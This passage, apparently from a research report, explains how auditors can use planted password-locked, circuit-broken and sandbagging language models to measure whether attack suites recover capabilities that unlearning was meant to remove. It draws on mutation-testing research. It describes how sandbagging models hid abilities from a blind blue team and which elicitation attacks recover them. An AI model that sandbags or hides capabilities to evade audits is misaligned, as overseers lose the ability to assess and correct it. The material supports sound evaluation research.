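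The password gives auditors an advantage over software testers, who often can't tell whether a surviving mutant is equivalent. If the password works, the capability is there and the model belongs in the denominator, even if every attack misses it. If the password fails, the model may have lost the capability or the lock may be faulty, so the auditor should exclude the model and report how many were excluded. Confirming the capability with one of the suite's own attacks would not work, because it would exclude the models that attack misses.

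### How similar the planted models should be

The best starting point is usually the audited model before unlearning, since it has the same size, design and general knowledge. A developer who filtered the training data has no such version, so the auditor would need a comparable model trained on the unfiltered text. If the hazardous material is too sensitive to share, the auditor could hide equally obscure but harmless facts instead, though this would make the test somewhat less realistic.

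Planted models may be easier targets than real ones even when they start from the same weights. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They caution that this kind of narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's internal processing, which may be easier to detect than a behaviour that emerged diffusely during ordinary training. The models often disclosed their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers collected those conversations, rewrote the replies to remove the disclosure, and trained the models on the result. An auditor could copy this approach by training some planted models to resist a few known attacks.

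The size of a hidden capability also affects whether a suite finds it. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a procedure for finding types of question on which a model makes unusually many errors, and tests it by planting such a pattern in simulated data. In two of its set-ups, the real difference in error rates had to reach 36 or 37 percentage points before the procedure found the pattern about 80% of the time. If an auditor plants only capabilities that raise a test score by 40 points, they learn little from the recovery score about the suite's chance of finding one that raises it by 10.

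### Models that lack the capability, and blinding

Some of the models under attack should be reference models that never had the capability, so any "recovery" from one is false. *Measurement Under Selection* uses the same kind of check. It shuffles the errors at random 50,000 times, and any pattern found after a shuffle is false by construction.

Unlearned models are unsuitable for this purpose because they may still have the capability. Taylor and colleagues faced this problem when they built harmless decoys. They could not reliably confirm that a model had lost an ability, so they accepted only decoys that scored within five points of the starting model. They also found that training on a single correct example, which always unlocked their sandbagging models, sometimes raised the scores of harmless models.

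Suppose that a suite reports recoveries from 90% of planted models and from 8 of 20 reference models. Then d is 0.9 and f, the chance of a false recovery, is 0.4. If the suite fails on the audited model, someone who started with a 0.2 probability that the capability is gone should raise it to

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.60

With no false recoveries, it would be 0.71. Even after a clean result on 20 reference models, f could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

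The people running the attacks should not know which models are planted, which are references and which is the real target, because they may try harder when they know there is something to find. Budd and colleagues regarded a double-blind experiment as the ideal way to evaluate a testing method, but thought it too expensive. Taylor and colleagues came closer with a refereed game between two teams. A red team built five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a blue team tried to identify the sandbagging ones without knowing how any of the five had been trained.

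Attackers could also recognise a planted model by signs of fine-tuning. To prevent this, the red team gave two of the harmless models and one of the sandbagging ones odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. Another harmless model was a small one with extra layers that only made it look bigger. In an audit, the reference models could go through the same password training as the planted ones, but without hiding any capability. The person who holds the passwords would give every model a random label, and each would receive the same attack budget. The attackers could tune their settings to each model, but they would have to use the same method to choose them every time.

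### Forty planted models

Suppose that an auditor builds 40 planted models and the suite recovers the capability from 36. The recovery score is 36/40, or 0.90. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of detection probabilities that fit this result reasonably well. For a score s from n models, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

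With s = 0.90 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.96. If all the attacks fail on the audited model and there are no false recoveries, a prior probability of 0.2 that the capability is gone rises to 0.52 when d is at the bottom of the interval (0.77), 0.71 when d = 0.90, and 0.86 when d is at the top (0.96).

Even if the suite recovered all 40 planted models, its detection probability d could still be as low as 0.93. By the rule of three, supporting a d of 0.99 would require recovering all of about 300 planted models. Taylor and colleagues built ten models in all and said this was too few to estimate detection rates.

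The interval also assumes that the 40 results are independent. Results from mutants usually aren't, and *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its own mutation scores. Planted models made from the same original by the same method are likely to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, 40 models made by four methods provide only four independent results. If the suite beats three of the methods, the interval runs from 0.30 to 0.95.

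The auditor should therefore report a score for each hiding method as well as the total. The 36 recoveries might be distributed like this:

| How the planted models hide the capability | Recovered | Recovery score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer | 12 of 12 | 1.00 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Imitating a weaker model | 12 of 12 | 1.00 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Scrambling hazardous text | 12 of 12 | 1.00 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
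| Hiding each fact separately | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.49 |
| All methods | 36 of 40 | 0.90 | 0.77 to 0.96 |

The suite never recovered a capability from a model that hid each fact separately. This failure is hard to see in the total because there were only four such models. If the auditor had built ten models of each type, the same recovery rate for each type would have given a total of 0.75.

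Real evaluations show the same problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that a statistical check for sandbagging caught 68 of 92 sandbagging runs (74%). It caught 28 of 31 runs when the underperformance was targeted and 29 of 30 when a trigger set it off, but only 11 of 31 when it was uniform. In two of the three versions of uniform sandbagging, the detection rate was 20% or less, not far above the 10% rate at which the check flagged genuine models.

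Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar spread when an AI agent investigated their models. The agent's average success rate across its tools at identifying the hidden behaviour was 51.3% in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. With the best tool, it succeeded 58.0% of the time overall, but in the hardest group no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent was looking for behaviours rather than capabilities, so the rates themselves don't apply to attacks on removed knowledge.

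The auditor also has to decide how likely each form of hiding is in the audited model. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the probabilities that a surviving capability would be hidden by each method, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the suite's recovery scores against them, then

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

The total of 0.90 in the example assumes a one-in-ten chance that a surviving capability would be hidden fact by fact, which was the share of such models in the planted set. If the developer's unlearning method makes this form of hiding as likely as all others combined, d falls to 0.5. The probability that the capability is gone then rises only from 0.2 to 0.33 when the suite fails to recover it.

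## Experiments that tested the attacks themselves

A recovery score requires targets that the auditor knows are breakable. Researchers have built such targets for image classifiers and language models, and found that attacks from peer-reviewed papers often missed weaknesses that were known to exist.

### A classifier with a guaranteed weakness

An adversarial example is an input, often an image, changed very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences, which they usually test by measuring the classifier's accuracy under attack. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) point out that a weak attack makes a vulnerable classifier look robust, and that stronger attacks later broke most published defences.

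Their binarization test gives the attack a target that certainly has an adversarial example. The usual rules let an attacker change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, so the permitted versions of an image form a box around it. For each image, the test typically works like this:

1. Draw 999 random versions of the image from inside the box and one from a corner, where every pixel has changed by the maximum amount.
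2. Run them all through the defended classifier as far as its last layer, and record the numbers that reach that layer.
3. Train a new last layer to give the corner version one label, and the original image and the other 999 versions another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Replace the old last layer with the new one, and run the original attack on the original image.

The corner version is now an adversarial example, because it is within the rules and gets a different label from the original. An attack that finds no adversarial example has therefore missed one that exists. The rest of the network stays the same, including whatever the defence did to it. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

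An attack can also score well because the target is easy. To check for this, the experiment included a random search that tried roughly as many altered images as the attack did. If the random search does nearly as well as the attack, a high score is little evidence that the attack is strong.

Three of the 13 defences they examined included a detector that rejects suspicious images. If the detector rarely reacted to the planted examples, an attack could pass the test while ignoring the detector. For these defences, they added an inverted test, in which the attack has to find an image that the detector rejects, and they required an attack to pass both tests.

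All 13 defences came from published papers. Other researchers had already broken 11 of them, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two, so all 13 original evaluations had overestimated the defence. The test detected this in 11 of the 13 evaluations.

The two defences that nobody had yet broken provide the best evidence for the test, because the researchers did not know in advance that those evaluations were flawed. One evaluation scored 0.04, meaning that its attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images. A failed attack was therefore almost no evidence that an image was safe. Someone who started with a 0.2 probability that it was safe should have raised that only to 0.21. Zimmermann and colleagues then found a bug in the evaluation code that let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing the bug and increasing the attack from 20 steps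 to 75 raised the score to 1.0. The corrected attack cut the defence's accuracy under attack from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

The other unbroken defence had a detector, which the original attack did not target. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack that targeted the classifier and the detector together scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy under attack from 99% to below 12%.

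### Two misleading passes and four low scores

Two flawed evaluations passed the test, for different reasons. In one, the attack worked but the researchers had used it wrongly. The attack tried to move each image away from the label the classifier had predicted instead of the correct one, so when the classifier had already made a mistake, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not expose this error because its modified classifier always labels the original image correctly, which makes the predicted and correct labels the same. An auditor of a language model could similarly score well on the planted models and then grade the real model's answers with the wrong answer key. Running the same code on the planted models and the real one prevents some of these mistakes, but not those that depend on a difference between the models.

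The other pass was misleading because the target was too easy. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images, even after Zimmermann and colleagues increased the number of inner versions to 9,999, so almost any attack would have passed.

By contrast, four of the stronger attacks had broken their defences but still scored below 0.95. An attack can do both because it can find many adversarial examples without finding nearly all of them. One attack's designers had noted that it could be improved, and two others came from a standard collection and were not adapted to the defence. A low score therefore makes an attack's failures weak evidence of safety, but doesn't cast doubt on its successes.

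The test's difficulty can be adjusted, which helps separate strong attacks from weak ones but also makes the test easier to abuse. Moving the new classifier's decision boundary closer to the corner version leaves fewer adversarial examples to find. On one defence, this lowered the scores of random search and of two weak attacks, which had left the classifier with 32.32% and 8.16% accuracy. A stronger attack, which had left it with 0.71%, kept a perfect score. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the result with random search. That comparison is essential because even a poor attack can pass if the target is made easy enough. An auditor would do better to fix the difficulty of the planted models before seeing how the suite performs.

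### Password-locked language models

Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, which perform like a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. They locked abilities in coding, mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and answering MMLU multiple-choice questions, then tried to recover them without the password. These ordinary abilities stood in for dangerous ones, and the locked models gave poor answers instead of refusing.

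On tasks that call for a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. Fine-tuning on examples from one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, sometimes even when each area had its own password.

The method depended on good examples, though. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own performance with the password, and adding more examples did not close the gap. On finding mistakes in code, even good reference answers left a large gap, probably because the original model had surpassed them through reinforcement learning. This is worrying for tests of dangerous skills, because a model may be better at a task than anyone available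 to write the examples. The lock also spread to areas its training had not covered, and fine-tuning on examples from those areas wasn't very effective.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to check answers but no examples. In one version, the model answered 640 problems in each of 50 rounds and trained on its best 64 answers each time. This recovered most of the ability in coding and in finding mistakes if the locked model already got enough answers right. It worked less well in mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model that got few answers right, which left little to reward. It failed completely against a model locked to produce random text. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) likewise reports that reinforcement learning failed to recover a strongly locked coding ability, though fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers recovered it in full.

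A lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually shallow. To test this, the researchers trained small models with 18 million weights on a toy task, locking some of them from the start of training. These models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as many examples as for models that acquired the lock later. The comparison is reassuring about fine-tuning attacks, although results from a toy task may be weak evidence about a large model. The researchers also warn that their locked models are a poor way to test jailbreaks, because they made no special effort to make the models resist jailbreaks.

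### Locks that resist particular attacks

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues added a harder target, a circuit-broken model. They made it by further training a password-locked model so that its activations move far from their usual values whenever the password is missing. This resembles the unlearning method of Li and colleagues, which also shifts activations, much more closely than an ordinary password lock does.

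According to Taylor and colleagues, *The Elicitation Game* found that fine-tuning on a few examples was effective against password-locked models. Steering, which shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction, largely failed against circuit-broken models in the same study, according to *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026).

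In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) ran several attacks on both kinds of locked model. They used a base version of the Mistral language model and one trained to follow instructions. The table shows the locked models' accuracy, in per cent, under each attack.

| Attack | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
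|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

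The last attack, which the paper introduces, compares how the model's attention heads (components that relate words to one another) work together when the model answers honestly and when it underperforms. It then trains small adjustments to the heads whose connections weaken most.

The best attack depended on the target. Prefilling scored highest on one circuit-broken model and lowest on the other, except for adding noise. Fine-tuning did poorly on the password-locked models, although Greenblatt and colleagues had found it highly effective. Its results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points in one case. The fine-tuning examples came from a pool of 400 MMLU questions, which the researchers also used to tune every attack. That pool may have been a poor fit for the password-locked models. An audit that recorded only that "fine-tuning failed" would omit how much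 the result can depend on the examples and settings.

Tan and colleagues tested a more precise attack on 48 locked models, which they made from three language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They used four kinds of lock: an instruction in the prompt, fine-tuning with a password, reinforcement learning that taught the model to underperform when it saw signs of an evaluation, and circuit breaking. The attack finds the direction in which the model's activations differ between its locked and unlocked states, then restores the unlocked value along that direction in a single layer. They measured its effect as

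R = (accuracy under attack − locked accuracy) / (unlocked accuracy − locked accuracy)

If a model scores 30% when locked and 80% when unlocked, an attack that brings it to 70% recovers 40 of the 50 missing points, so R = 0.8. An attack counted as a success if R was 0.7 or more. The attack succeeded on 28 of the 33 models with the first three kinds of lock and on none of the 15 circuit-broken models.

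They attribute the difference to when the model's computation determines that it will underperform. In most of the first 33 models, the early layers encode this along one direction in the activations, and a later layer uses that signal to determine the answer. Changing the signal between those two points restores the ability. Circuit breaking alters the activations throughout a band of middle layers, so a single correction cannot undo it.

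A second attack inserted the internal traces of the password into every layer. It fully recovered the ability in all 30 password-locked models, including the circuit-broken ones. It worked about as well with the traces of a wrong password in the same format, so an attacker wouldn't need to know the exact password.

These results are useful for understanding how locks work, but they overstate what an auditor could do with a real model. Tan and colleagues found the direction for the first attack by running 40 questions through each model in both its locked and unlocked states. The second attack needed something close to the password. Someone auditing an unlearned model has neither an unlocked version nor a near-password, so 28 out of 33 is not the chance that this attack would find a hidden capability in an audit.

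### A blind trial

The game that Taylor and colleagues refereed was closer to an audit, because the blue team did not know which of its five models were sandbagging. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could do anything except train the models. It classified one model correctly and was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbagging models.

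Most of the team's mistakes came from prompting. The team expected helpful or unusual prompts to improve a sandbagging model more than a harmless one, but Cedar improved less than some of the harmless models. Its red-team designers had trained it to imitate the full range of a weaker model's predictions, so even its wrong answers looked natural.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct example revealed that Cedar was sandbagging, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. The other sandbagging model, Oak, hid only its ability to solve hacking exercises. The team had correctly suspected Oak in the first phase, but then fine-tuned it on examples from other tasks, saw no improvement on hacking, and lowered its estimate that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. The team read too much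 into the failed attack, since training on other tasks was very unlikely to unlock an ability hidden so narrowly.

The team ran out of time before it could fine-tune Oak on a hacking example. When it did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raised the score by only 13 points, so much of the improvement came from something other than removing the lock. An attack's detection probability can therefore be lower in an audit, where people have to choose what to try first, than in a paper.

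Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to comply with harmful requests, to see whether this would stop them from underperforming. Refusals fell nearly to zero, but performance on the other tests did not improve. *The Elicitation Game* had reported success with this kind of training. Taylor and colleagues suggest that earlier studies did better because their training data was much closer to the tasks they tested.

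### Facts hidden by an unlearning method

Deeb and Roger planted facts in a language model and used a real unlearning method to hide them. The facts were random birth years for invented people, as in their control experiment. The researchers made sure that the facts would survive by training different layers in turn:

1. They froze the second half of the model's layers and trained the first half until the model answered 98% of the birthday questions correctly.
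2. They froze the first half, which now held the facts, and applied gradient difference, one of the unlearning methods from their main experiments, to the second half.

Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The facts were still there because the first half of the model had not changed, but the second half had learned to stop them from reaching the answer.

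The model also had to keep correctly answering questions about other random birthdays. Without that requirement, it could have learned a general rule to get birthdays wrong, and fine-tuning on a few birthdays might easily have undone that rule. Deeb and Roger wanted the model to hide particular people's birthdays, which they expected to be harder to undo.

They then attacked the model with their usual method, fine-tuning it on some of the hidden facts and testing it on the rest. Accuracy returned to 83%. New learning cannot explain this, because the untaught model in the control experiment reached only 31.2%. The recovery may have been close to complete, because the unlearning had also lowered accuracy to 82% on the birthdays the model was supposed to keep.

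This planted model also helps to interpret another of their results. When they used ordinary gradient difference to unlearn birthdays that they had taught a model by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was less than 35%. On its own, that could mean either that the facts were gone or that the attack was too weak. Unlearning more likely removed most of the facts, because the attack had worked on the model built to hide birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove than those learned in pretraining, where their attack recovered so much.

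The evidence is limited because the experiment included only one model built to hide facts this way. By the Wilson interval, one recovery from one such model is consistent with a detection probability as low as 0.21. The model also hides all the facts in the same half of its network, so the experiment doesn't test the attack against facts hidden in separate places.

### Canaries in the training data

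In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) tested image classifiers using canaries, which are deliberately planted training examples. The idea comes from tests of whether a training method protects private data. Before training a defended classifier, they gave a small share of the images a wrong label, usually the class that another model ranked second most likely. After training, they checked which canaries the classifier had learned to mislabel, then tried to make it output the correct label by changing the pixels slightly.

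With one standard defence and 1% of the images used as canaries, the classifier learned the wrong label for 67.4% of the canaries. The attack restored the correct label for 91.10% of those, while a conventional attack with the same limit on pixel changes succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images. With half that limit, the canary attack succeeded 61.13% of the time. Against two other defences, its success rates were 88.59% and 64.29%, although the conventional attack succeeded at about the same rate against all three.

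Jung and Szyller conclude that average accuracy under attack conceals a defence's weakest points. The canaries seem to find weak points, but comparing them with ordinary images does not fairly measure how much conventional tests miss. The canary attack pushes an image back towards its correct label, which the other training images of that class support, while the conventional attack pushes an image towards a wrong one. Jung and Szyller also chose canaries they expected to be near a decision boundary. In an experiment on one defence, the canary attack restored 64.29% of the chosen canaries but 53.91% of randomly selected ones, while the conventional attack succeeded about 39% of the time in each case.

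They also tested two defences that mathematically guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer. None of the canary attacks succeeded within the guaranteed range. But that range was much smaller for canaries than for ordinary images. For one defence, it averaged 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images.

This method is meant to test the defence, not the attack. Unlike Zimmermann and colleagues' construction, which guarantees that an adversarial example exists within the rules, a canary may have no permitted change that restores its correct label. If the attack fails on a canary, nobody can tell whether the attack was weak or the task was impossible. The recovery rate on canaries is therefore not a detection probability, and using it as one would be especially misleading if the canaries are easier to attack than real weaknesses.

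### What a pass would support

The studies also differ in what they planted and how closely it resembles the thing an auditor wants to find.

| Study | What the researchers planted | How they knew it was there | How hard it was to find | What success would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | An adversarial example near each image | They built the last layer around it | 11 of 13 published attacks failed | The attack can find weaknesses of this difficulty in this defended network |
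| Greenblatt and colleagues | Abilities locked by a password | The password restored them | Often one good example, but a few hundred for MMLU | The attack can undo a simple lock |
| Tan and colleagues | Abilities behind four kinds of lock | The trigger changed accuracy by at least 20 points | A one-layer edit worked on 28 of 33 models, but on none of the 15 circuit-broken ones | The edit works on that kind of lock for someone who can compare both states |
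| Deeb and Roger | Random birth years in the first half of the layers | Those layers stayed frozen during unlearning | Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 35% to 83% | The attack can undo unlearning confined to the later layers |
| Jung and Szyller | Wrong labels on training images | The classifier repeated them | The attack restored 64% to 91% of the learned canaries | The attack can exploit weak points, but its failures remain ambiguous |

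Zimmermann and colleagues' test is the most direct of these because it runs the attack on the same defended network as the original evaluation, apart from the last layer. A pass is evidence about that attack against that defence. They treat passing as necessary but not sufficient to show that the attack is good enough, since real adversarial examples may be harder to find than planted ones.

Password-locked models are a weaker basis for judging an audit of unlearning, because the lock differs from the developer's method. An attack that unlocks all of them might still fail on a model with scrambled activations. The reverse is also possible, since prefilling did better on one of the circuit-broken models than on either password-locked one. An auditor therefore can't rank planted models from easy to hard and assume that an attack that works on the hardest will work on the rest.

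Deeb and Roger's construction could bring an audit closer to the first study's design. The auditor would train harmless invented facts into the first half of the layers in a copy of the original model, freeze those layers, and apply the developer's unlearning method to the rest. The auditor could then test the suite against that method, knowing that the facts were still in the weights. However, if the method normally changes the early layers, freezing them changes the method too, and the suite's success on the planted model would be weaker evidence about the real one.

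## Whether a suite's score predicts unseen cases

A recovery score measures how often a suite finds deliberately hidden capabilities. The auditor also needs to know whether the suite would find knowledge that a developer's removal method accidentally left behind. Software engineers have had the same doubt about the mutation score, and several groups have checked that score against real faults made by programmers.

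### Planted faults and real ones

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, made an early comparison of mutants with real faults. They used Space, a C program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency. People had found 38 faults in it during testing and use. The researchers ran 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each on these faults and on a tenth of the mutants their tool could make. The median suite caught 75% of the mutants and 76% of the real faults.

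The median detection rates for mutants and real faults match, but they could match even if the two rates were unrelated across suites. The match therefore doesn't show that a suite that catches more mutants also catches more real faults. Individual suites caught between 65% and 82% of the mutants and between 53% and 97% of the real faults.

The other seven programs in the study contained handwritten faults meant to be realistic. On these programs, the median suite caught between 91% and 99% of the mutants but only 57% to 90% of the handwritten faults. Selection probably explains much of the gap, because the collection excluded any fault that 350 or more tests detected. An auditor who discarded planted models for being too easy to detect would make a suite look weaker in the same way.

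*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real faults from five Java programs. For each fault, it used the developers' own tests to build pairs of suites that differed by a single test, which exposed the fault. If mutants (small artificial faults) are good substitutes for real ones, adding that test should raise the mutation score, the share of mutants a suite detects. The score rose in 362 of 480 pairs (75%), while statement coverage rose in only 222 (46%).

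For 95 of the faults, the tests that exposed the fault killed no additional mutants. Just and colleagues reviewed these faults by hand and judged that better mutation tools could imitate 32 of them. They saw no suitable kind of mutant for the other 63, most of which were faulty algorithms that the programmers had to modify or rewrite. A suite could kill every mutant without containing a test that exposes such a fault. The counterpart in an audit is a capability hidden in a way that nobody knows how to plant.

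Even real faults that had matching mutants usually had only a few. A test that exposed a fault without running any new code killed only two more mutants on average, so finding a serious fault could leave the overall score almost unchanged. This is another reason to report recovery scores separately for each hiding method.

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 suites automatically. Suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real fault, and the correlation was usually moderate or strong. It was significantly stronger than the correlation for statement coverage in four of the five programs. But they did not control for the number of tests in a suite, which led to a long argument.

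### The dispute over suite size

Larger suites kill more mutants and also find more real faults, so mutation score and fault detection can rise together even if the score has no predictive value of its own. Suppose each attack in a suite has a 10% chance of recovering any given planted capability and, separately, a 10% chance of recovering the real one. A suite of 5 attacks recovers each capability about 41% of the time, and a suite of 30 does so about 96% of the time. Across suites of many sizes, those with high recovery scores would usually find the real capability. Among suites of 5 attacks, though, the score would not predict which ones find it.

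Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) looked for this effect in code coverage. They drew 31,000 suites of 3 to 3,000 tests from five Java projects, according to Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*. When they ignored suite size, coverage correlated moderately to strongly with the share of mutants (artificial faults) a suite detected. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was negligible to moderate. Because the study used mutants, its result doesn't directly concern real faults.

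In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) studied 231 real faults from Java programs and 68 from C programs. For each fault, they drew 10,000 suites of varying sizes and calculated the correlation between a suite's mutation score and whether the suite found the fault. Most values lay between 0.35 and 0.75, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When they compared only suites of the same size, the values fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20. They concluded that size explained most of the relationship.

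But their study also contains evidence for the mutation score. They compared the top-scoring 10% of suites with all suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the high-scoring suites were more likely to find the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java faults and 46 for the C faults. There was no significant improvement for 93 of the Java faults and 9 of the C faults.

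Chen and colleagues reanalysed the same 231 Java faults and argued that the low correlations were misleading. The correlation between a score and a yes-or-no outcome has a maximum below 1, which drops as the outcome becomes more one-sided. In one case, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool exposed the fault. A random suite containing a tenth of the pool misses all 23 with a probability of about 0.9^23, or 0.09, so it finds the fault about 91% of the time. If the mutation scores follow a bell curve, the correlation then can't exceed 0.56. With larger suites the maximum falls towards 0, because nearly every suite finds the fault whatever its mutation score.

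They also object to treating size as a separate cause. Programmers add tests because the suite misses something, such as a line of code that no test has run, not to reach a set number of tests. The suite grows as a result, so holding size constant can remove part of the benefit researchers are trying to measure.

Chen and colleagues then made a more direct comparison by building suites one test at a time. In some suites they kept a test only if it raised coverage, and in others only if it killed a new mutant. Both methods found more faults than a random selection of the same number of tests. Choosing by coverage did at least as well as choosing by mutants until no new code was left to reach. Using coverage first and then switching to mutants worked best.

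This is better evidence than the correlations because it tests whether using the mutation score as a guide works better than simply adding tests. The results for the high-scoring suites in the earlier study are consistent with this. The mutation score therefore seems to provide some information beyond the size of the suite, but size inflated the strong correlations that made the score look like a close substitute for real faults.

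### Faults that nobody had found yet

These collections of real faults contain only faults that somebody had already found, and usually only those that a known test could expose. Ahmed, Gopinath and colleagues, in *Can Testedness be Effectively Measured?*, came closer to predicting unseen ones. They took 49 Java projects as they stood on 1 December 2014 and measured how well the existing tests covered each piece of code and killed its mutants. They then counted subsequent bug fixes to the same code. Because they compared pieces of code under the same tests, suite size couldn't easily explain the result.

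Code with higher mutation scores tended to need fewer bug fixes later, but the correlation was very weak, at −0.12 for single statements and −0.16 for methods (named blocks of code that perform a task). A simple threshold predicted bug fixes better. Statements that no test had run later received 1.20 bug fixes on average, compared with 0.68 for statements that at least one test had run. Code on which the tests killed at least 75% of the mutants needed about half as many fixes as the rest.

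The fix counts are rough, because Ahmed and colleagues used an automatic classifier that recognised only 43% of bug fixes in a check against human labels. Programmers who test their code well may also write it more carefully, so their code may need fewer fixes later even if the tests did nothing. Still, the pattern suggests that while a suite that recovers 20% of planted models is clearly weak, the difference between 88% and 92% is a poor reason to trust one suite more than another, even with enough planted models to measure it precisely.

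### Comparing attack suites at equal budget

An auditor can use a recovery score to choose between suites or to interpret the result of a finished audit. Only choosing between suites requires correcting the score for size.

Suppose that suite A recovers 36 of 40 planted models with 1,000 hours of computing, and suite B recovers 30 with 100 hours. If A recovers only 24 when limited to 100 hours, B is the better choice for an auditor with no more than 100 hours available. Comparing the suites at several budgets would show whether A overtakes B at larger ones, as mutants overtook coverage once coverage had nothing left to add.

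Once the audit is over, it does not matter whether the suite's detection probability came from clever attacks or a large budget, because Bayes' rule uses only the chance that the suite would have recovered a surviving capability. But the score must come from planted models that received the same budget as the audited model. If the auditor spent 1,000 hours on each planted model and 100 on the real one, the score of 36 out of 40 would overstate how thoroughly the real model was tested.

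The number of attacks is a poor measure of budget. Chen and colleagues make the same point about tests, since a programmer can merge a suite into one long test without changing what it does or the resources it uses. They recommend measuring those resources directly, for instance by giving each method the same time to generate tests.

Attacks on language models differ greatly in how much computing they use. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the two input searches that used the most computing took between 2,560 and 25,600 runs of the model, whereas the fine-tuning attacks took between 1 and 50 training steps. But fine-tuning also requires access to the weights and a supply of suitable text, and an attacker who lacks these can't always make up for them with more computing. A fair comparison has to match access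 and text as well as computing.

### Eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models

Che and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on whether some attacks predict the success of others. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to try to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology, and saved eight copies of the model during each method's training. They added one model that other researchers had already published, for a total of 65 models.

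They ran 11 attacks on every model. Five were input attacks. Three of these searched automatically for effective text, one searched using text proposed by another language model, and one was a prompt written by a person. The other six were tampering attacks. Two of these shifted the numbers passing through the model, one deleted 15% of the weights, one fine-tuned the model on unrelated encyclopedia articles, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one by changing all the weights and the other by training a small add-on.

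Each input attack had to find a single piece of text that worked on any question. This makes it harder for the text itself to supply the answers, as it could if the attack tailored it to one question.

To choose the best copy from each method, Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

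General ability is a weighted average of scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning and one test of longer written answers, which counts for half. A score of 1 means that the model can only guess about hazardous biology and has lost no general ability. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, came closest to 1. It lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01, for a score of (0.44 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.25), or 0.96.

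The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best copy from each method. The last column gives a rating, from 0 to 1, of the model's longer answers before any attack.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Quality of longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
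| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
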